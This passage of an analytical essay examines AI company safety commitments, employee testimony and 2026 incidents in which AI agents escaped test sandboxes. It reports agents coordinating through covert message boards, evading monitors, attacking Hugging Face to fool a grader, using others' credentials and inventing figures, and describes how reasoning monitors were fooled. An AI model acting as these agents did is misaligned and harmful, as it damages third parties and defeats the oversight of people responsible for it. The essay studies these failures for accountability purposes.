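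Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it was binding. The layout of version 2.2 helps explain that impression. Its opening sentence describes a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the exception for competitors is in footnote 17, attached to a paragraph about how the company approves changes to the policy.

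### The Seoul promises and the missing reports

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Judging by METR's comparison, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the companies missing from the comparison.

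Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks well before the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the final days. xAI had only a draft in time for Paris and promised a revised version within three months, but took more than six. At the Paris summit, OpenAI cited its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk as evidence of compliance, then replaced the rule two months later. It had said a revision was coming, but a government relying on the February document would soon have had outdated information.

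The companies' promise in Seoul not to proceed made no exception for cases where competitors go ahead. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, although the companies set their own thresholds and can therefore redefine what they promised.

Companies have been less punctual with reports on individual models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its safety report about six weeks after that. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. A late report can still inform researchers, but it comes too late for people outside the company to question the decision to release the model. California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks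 and to report on new frontier models by the time they release them, so a developer that fails to publish a report there may be breaking the law as well as its own commitment.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had not signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2025 it released v3.2, which it described as only slightly behind the best American models, and made the weights public. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. The model was probably too weak to be truly dangerous, as Transformer acknowledged, but users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model after release.

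### Promises that became stricter

By contrast, OpenAI's most important change since 2025 came after the Hugging Face break-in, when it extended its work on monitoring, alignment and containment to all stages of training. It accepted delays in August 2026 to do this.

Anthropic has mostly tightened its rules on disclosure and review. Its risk reports must cover models it uses only internally if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. In July the company promised to disclose every redaction in the public version, but it also loosened the rule on who must receive the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 staff.

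Anthropic had also completed two of the Roadmap's goals by April, although one was only to launch ambitious research projects on security. It has promised to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a rival introduces, if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival. That could spread good practice, but Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay a model to match a safeguard. These rules make Anthropic explain itself more often and to more people, but none of them requires it to stop.

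### When a rival will not stop

The best defence of the looser promises is that careless companies may take the lead if a rule binds only careful ones. If Anthropic had paused in 2025, DeepSeek would presumably have released v3.2 anyway. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", in an interview quoted by Futurism.

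But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop would matter only when stopping meant falling behind. A promise that a company can drop because of competition fails when the temptation to take risks is greatest. Every company can also make the same excuse, truthfully pointing to another that has not stopped, so none of them stops.

Much depends on whether a pause by one company would change what the others do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. Karnofsky expects that most people would see it as a false alarm as long as the evidence remains ambiguous, but allows that a lone pause might one day be the best way to warn people.

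The delays of 2026 have weakened Kaplan's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still among the leaders, and Anthropic evidently thought by November that a delay would help. But halts of a few weeks are weak evidence about whether a company could survive the years-long pause Karnofsky feared.

Careless rivals also do not fully explain the revision, because footnote 17 of version 2.2 already covered them. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival's recklessness made its own contribution to the danger small, but it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was expected to stop unless it had a reason to continue, and version 3.0 reversed that presumption.

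Williams and Freund defend the reversal partly because the old exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. The new policy creates the same temptation, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models' risks with those that rivals already create. However, the new policy adds a requirement that both the board and the Trust approve the risk report if that comparison plays a major role in the decision.

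## What happens when staff see a warning sign?

In the best-documented case, staff at OpenAI saw warning signs three times in about six weeks in 2026, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. The company's AI agents, copies of a model that use software tools on their own, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible.

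### From May to July

The agents were doing practice tasks and tests on OpenAI's research computers, mostly without permission to use the internet or contact one another. They exploited a shared service for installing software, which let them exchange messages, reach the internet and eventually attack outside systems.

In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told.

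On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They recognised that the agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed the service, which failed. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control, and they took the service offline. Over two days they removed a shared password, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. But OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed the software but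 did not address the agents' habit of looking for ways around it.

Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI staff finally investigated and began stopping the tests after an alert that agents were attacking the company's internal systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public the following day.

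### The failures OpenAI names

In a summary published with the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges gaps in monitoring and weak escalation, meaning that warnings did not lead the right people to act.

Some of the tests most likely to produce an attack had the least supervision. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many of its large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It had also left out the safeguards it gives customers' models, because it wanted to measure the agents' full hacking ability.

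OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since the company improved the monitors with hindsight during its investigation. Even an earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent the breach. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders understood much of what they were seeing, but the test continued.

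The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. OpenAI explains that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer would want to know whether an intruder had got in, while an alignment researcher would want to know why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating. The responders had evidence that should have interested both, but OpenAI apparently had no clear rule for when one group had to call the other.

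OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, already had a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But staff can follow its procedures only if they recognise an incident when they find one.

### Who may now stop a run

Under the new rules, OpenAI's monitors page security and research staff about severe alerts at any hour, and whoever answers is allowed to end the experiment. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

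If both steps take the full time, an agent could continue for about an hour after detection. That would have been fast enough to make a difference in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. But it could be too slow for an attack that does damage in minutes. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

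In June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Under the new 30-minute rule, a severe alert stops the work unless staff can show that the alert was a mistake. If they confirm that the agents are misbehaving, the work must stop even if they judge the behaviour tolerable. On 27 June, staff seem to have made roughly that judgement and carried on.

Much therefore depends on which alerts count as severe, and in August OpenAI was still writing the definitions. It said they would cover attempts to get around technical boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders had found signs of both in June. OpenAI also promised to specify who decides when to pause a run, isolate a system, notify victims and approve a restart. Approving a restart needs as much care as stopping a run, because the attack on Hugging Face followed a restart that OpenAI had approved.

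OpenAI's halt to frontier training in September suggests that staff have since become readier to stop.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

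They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected a common account of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader into accepting them. OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat.

The investigators received around 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to get through them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers.

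OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the team's discovery in May and most of the agents' attack on OpenAI itself, which continued until 19 July. During that attack, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said this attack was probably more important than the one on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it.

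The decisions of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period the investigators were permitted to examine, but the seven agreed questions were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The investigators had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They spoke with nine researchers at some length, mainly to understand the agents and the data. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days after that date.

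OpenAI has published only a few sentences about why the on-call staff let the test continue, who knew about the discovery in May, and what the people who approved the restart had read. Those sentences are not enough to establish the answers. The company devoted its technical report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its response processes separately. A review of safety culture would start with those processes, by interviewing the staff on duty and reading what they wrote at the time.

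The terms also affected the investigators' independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and reported that they did not, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

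David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that there is a structural problem because outside investigators need the company's goodwill to get access again. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but object that it chose both the investigators and what they saw. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data when they pointed out gaps. The added data greatly improved the account of the agents, but the inquiry still did not cover management.

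### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

That spring, OpenAI agents took over part of DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. They made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on how to cheat at tasks and hide from monitors. A moderator began deleting the pages in early June, and the agents made backups in response. Activity peaked in the week after 16 June and fell to zero on 22 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

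Independent researchers found the edits in late August. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter published on 4 September, cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate this kind of activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged the incident the next day, Satter reported.

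It is unclear when OpenAI first knew, and its statement gave no date. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers took this to mean that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew by 22 June that agents were colluding on a public website. That was five days before the on-call staff let ExploitGym continue.

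OpenAI said it treated the two cases differently because Hugging Face was a security incident, which it disclosed a day after tracing it, while the wiki involved misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The division between security and alignment that had confused the internal response also affected what the public learned. OpenAI is right that there was no agreed standard. Even the European code of practice it had signed, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, did not clearly cover such a case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

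The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for a company's silence when someone has asked it for information. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more cases. Any employee may now flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more work within twelve. It set no deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Hugging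 Face case would have been in that last group. The framework therefore sets no deadline for the incidents that matter most.

The six reports show how long OpenAI used to take to publish such findings. It discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, almost four months before it published them. In one of those, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find. In another of the six cases, models used a software repository as a message board, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

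### How Anthropic, Meta and Google compare

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May to early July | Outside researchers in late August, though OpenAI reportedly knew earlier | 4 September |
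| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September |

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified three break-ins the next day, started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published an account one week after the review began.

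That was fast, but the first of those break-ins had happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had realised that the environment was connected to the internet. The two victims Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything either. OpenAI staff saw warning signs and failed to act on them, whereas Anthropic has described no comparable early warning to its staff. Anthropic's failure was that nobody had checked the connections or read the records closely enough.

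Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for a METR investigation, it found a batch that its search had missed, which included the January break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. It is a good sign that Anthropic publicly withdrew a flattering explanation, but the change is also a reason to be careful with any company's first account of its own incident, including OpenAI's.

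Anthropic gave METR better terms than OpenAI did. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR could therefore ask how staff made decisions.

The company has since secured its test environments, set requirements for outside partners and added more monitoring. When it tested the new monitors on the incidents, those that block dangerous actions as they happen worked reliably. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. OpenAI's new alerts also rely partly on models' written reasoning, so they could have the same weakness.

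In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Google confirmed similar incidents in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI was therefore not unusual in failing to notice an attack while it was under way, but it differed from the others in how much its staff had already seen.

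### Accident, overload or normalisation of deviance?

OpenAI's own description comes closest to portraying the incident as an unforeseeable accident. OpenAI called it the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent agents faced impossible tasks and influenced one another. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws. Perrow's theory of complex systems fits this part well. OpenAI had set up the shared service partly to reduce the agents' direct contact with the internet, but this safeguard also connected agents that were meant to be separate.

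By 7 July, a manager who knew what agents had already done would have had good reason to expect them to try to escape again, though nobody could have predicted the particular flaws. Agents had reached the internet, coordinated in secret and taken control of an internal system. In late May some had also used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has found no link between that activity and the July break-in.

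Overload explains why no manager seems to have seen the whole problem. Different teams saw different parts of it, and staff were finding other cases of misbehaviour in the same weeks. Those who responded on 5 July also had to restore a broken service. The dates may have mattered too, since 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July was the Sunday after Independence Day. But OpenAI hasn't published how many people were on duty or how many alerts they had to handle. Overload can't fully excuse the restart, because the company had just discovered that agents could take over part of its network, and no customer was waiting for the test results that week.

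The decision of 27 June looks most like normalisation of deviance. The responders identified the forbidden behaviour and let it continue. OpenAI was used to seeing its models cheat. It describes fighting this kind of cheating as "a constant effort", and until then the consequences had apparently been minor, so a message board full of agents swapping tips could easily look like another familiar nuisance.

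The pattern is much less developed than it was at NASA, where it lasted for years. At OpenAI the whole sequence took less than two months, and the people who approved the restart apparently did not know what their colleagues had tolerated. They also took the service down when they found a serious breach. The eve of the Challenger launch is a closer parallel, because the senior officials who approved the launch were similarly uninformed.

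The most likely explanation is therefore that staff had begun to treat agents' rule-breaking as routine, and that poor communication then kept the evidence from the people who could have stopped the tests. The on-call staff's notes from 27 June could show which mattered more. If they let the test run because agents often did such things, OpenAI has a cultural problem that faster alerts will not solve. The new rules may fix most of the problem if the staff instead had too many alarms and no one to call.

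## What do current and former employees report?

Most current and former AI company employees who have spoken out say their companies build new models faster than safety work can keep up. They include people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026 and several senior researchers who stayed. They disagree about whether top managers understand the danger and whether training should stop. They mostly describe general habits and pressures, so their testimony is better evidence of what it is like to work at these companies than of how management reached a particular decision.

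| Witness | Work | Best placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| David Robinson, left OpenAI | Led the writing of safety reports for major launches | How much time and care went into a launch |
| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | Researched how to train models | How people who build models regard the danger |
| Joe Benton, left Anthropic | Managed a safety research team | Whether safety research gets enough support |
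| Josh Engels, left Google DeepMind | Safety research | How well researchers understand alignment |
| Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic | Leads alignment science | Whether Anthropic has a plan for much more capable models |
| Jakub Pachocki, still at OpenAI | Chief scientist | What OpenAI's research leadership believes |

### David Robinson on OpenAI's launches

Robinson resigned around the end of September 2026, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

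In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected above all to iterative deployment, which he described as trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. In passages quoted by Mint, he blamed a culture of very confident people who approach safety with "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. He also thought AI companies made too little use of safety expertise from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

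Robinson called incidents like the attack on Hugging Face "typical of the industry", Financial Express reported. He also cited a more recent case in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

Robinson's job gave him a good view of the evidence OpenAI had when it released a model, but probably a weaker view of decisions about training. His criticism is more credible because it also reflects on launches whose safety reports he oversaw. But his essay, at about 1,270 words, is too short to show what staff rushed or skipped at each launch. An obvious question for him is which of the 12 launches he would have delayed, and for how long.

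OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its actions in August and September support the second claim. Robinson left at about the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and ended its 11-day halt, so he was criticising the company during some of its most cautious weeks. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI mostly halted training after incidents, and repairing things after they fail is what Robinson meant by trial and error.

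### Three researchers who left in late summer

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, in a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as responsible.

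If Coxon is right, better information about the danger might change behaviour at OpenAI but would have little effect at Anthropic, where people already have it.

Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, or became his to keep, which supports his sincerity. It also suggests that he was there for only about ten months, if Anthropic uses the one-year wait common among technology companies.

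Benton left Anthropic in late August and explained why on 11 September. He had managed its Scalable Oversight team, according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and said that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

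A manager of safety researchers should know whether they have enough people and computing power. But Benton gave no figures for either, so his claim is harder to check than the 2024 complaint about the Superalignment team's computing budget.

Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time as Benton. He wrote that there was a "terrifying chance" of immense harm from AI within five years, and that researchers needed more time to learn how well aligned current systems are. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that he had enjoyed his work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he left because the stakes were so high. His account is therefore useful evidence about the state of the science, but weak evidence about how Google's managers behaved.

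These witnesses share colleagues and read the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be. Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to write when he did. Benton and Engels both went to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's work depends on companies and the public wanting outside evaluators, so both men now have a professional interest in what they recommend, though they may well have chosen METR because they already held these views.

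A former employee's job title also needs checking. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril", news reports described him as head of its Safeguards Research team. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was fair, though it also played down an awkward departure. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he mentioned Anthropic only vaguely, so outsiders learned little about the company from his letter.

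### What people who stayed say

Two of Coxon's colleagues supported much of his account while keeping their jobs. Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. His statement is unusually valuable because he both defends his employer and makes a serious admission against it.

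Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers can nudge a model towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align it.

The 10% figure was Hubinger's own estimate. As the story spread, The Indian Express wrongly attributed it to Coxon, and Financial Express wrongly presented it as a warning from Anthropic, turning one employee's opinion into a company position. The figure also didn't come from a calculation, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside an AI company, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Critics object that nobody can verify or disprove these warnings. That is a good reason not to treat the estimates as measurements, but it doesn't affect testimony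 about how a company works.

Pachocki's views are hard to reconcile with Coxon's description of OpenAI. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published an essay arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that without action, a genuine loss of control was entirely possible. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment.

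OpenAI therefore has people near the top who take the danger seriously. But Coxon was talking about the staff in general, and a few prominent essays don't show whether staff widely share that concern. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Pachocki's words "for much longer" did not rule that out.

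The most favourable detailed account by a former OpenAI employee is probably that of Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build the coding tool Codex and left in 2025 after about a year. In a largely admiring essay, he wrote that safety mattered more inside the company than its critics assumed, and that many people worked on it. But he saw more attention to practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to the possibility of AI seeking power. He also recalled with some pride that the team took Codex from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks.

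French-Owen and Robinson disagree about whether OpenAI's culture is healthy, but they describe the same fast pace. Their agreement is stronger evidence than another warning from a safety researcher would be, because one of them meant the description as praise. Anthropic has also admitted that it produced practice tasks faster than it could check them, which supports their accounts.

The nonprofit Palisade Research has gathered video testimonies from staff, including the claim that employers praise building models more than caution. A company could check this by comparing the promotions and bonuses of people who shipped a model with those of people who delayed one.

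### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debate. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, the two main worries are that models learn to game their training rewards, getting around safeguards to do so, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

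An unnamed researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also mentions the option of offering the models only through specialised business, scientific and mathematical products. Either way of limiting release would leave the danger inside the company, where staff would still use the model.

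Anonymity lets current employees speak with less risk to their jobs, so the report is less skewed towards people who have quit. But it also means readers can't tell whether a source is an engineer who watched a model deceive its monitors or someone who heard about it secondhand, and "familiar with the internal debate" might include people who don't work at either company. The disagreement among the sources is mildly reassuring, because sources who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on what to demand.

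Public documents support part of the account. OpenAI had already acknowledged that models like Astra could evade its monitors, at least when told to. The claim that employees are struggling to control much stronger models inside the company is harder to check, because outsiders can't test those models.

Neither company denied the substance of the claims. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even when this was costly. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. This is presumably the delay that Amodei announced six days later.

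TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) also reports that several sources thought some top executives had lost touch with the risks, and that some employees feared executives would put profit first. Marks had said nearly the opposite in September: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had also described executives who were frightened in private.

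Both descriptions could be accurate. The sources may have had different executives in mind, since Marks works at Anthropic and the report covered two companies. An executive can also believe that AI might cause human extinction without knowing what happened in last week's tests. In July, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board their colleagues had found. The anonymous sources could help settle the question by describing a meeting where an executive heard about a specific danger and dismissed it.

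### How many employees agree?

No public survey appears to have asked a representative sample of staff at frontier developers about safety. The closest available count of staff views comes from Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 petition asking the US government to support a way of deliberately slowing AI development. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Nolan later put the number above 1,300.

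Far more people signed the petition than the few who resign, and the signers include senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In a statement attached to the petition, Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI pressures companies to cut corners on safety. But the petition doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic ended up supporting it themselves, so signing did not express much dissent. An employee could also have signed because rivals seemed reckless, while being satisfied with their own management.

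Surveys of AI researchers in general can't substitute for accounts from AI developers' employees. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts polled people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, from about 17% of those it contacted. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Many of these researchers worked at universities, and the questions were about the technology, not about how any employer handled it.

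An earlier attempt to gather views from inside the companies relied on interviews. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* covered a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI. The firm spoke with more than 200 people, only some of whom worked at AI companies. By comparison, the panel that examined Boeing held about as many interviews on that one company and could also read its internal documents.

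A useful survey would cover what employees have seen for themselves, such as whether they had reported a concern in the past year, whether anything changed as a result, and whether they had seen a colleague suffer for speaking up. It would also need to include people who build products and train models, because safety researchers are more likely to have joined because they were worried about AI risk.

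This self-selection also distorts comparisons between companies. Most public testimony comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have hired many people who worry about catastrophic risk. If a developer hired few such people, few employees would resign in alarm however it behaved, so the relative silence from xAI and the Chinese companies is not evidence of a better culture.

### The complaints and the silence of 2024

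Robinson acknowledged that his kind of resignation had become a cliché. Jan Leike set the pattern when he left OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he knew about the dispute over the team's computing budget firsthand because he had led the team.

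Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had gone. Such departures also affect the evidence from current employees, who may sound calmer once the most worried people have left, even if nothing has improved.

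Some former employees had stayed silent because of their contracts. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the terms to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them in Vox in May 2024.

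OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, but Vox later published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

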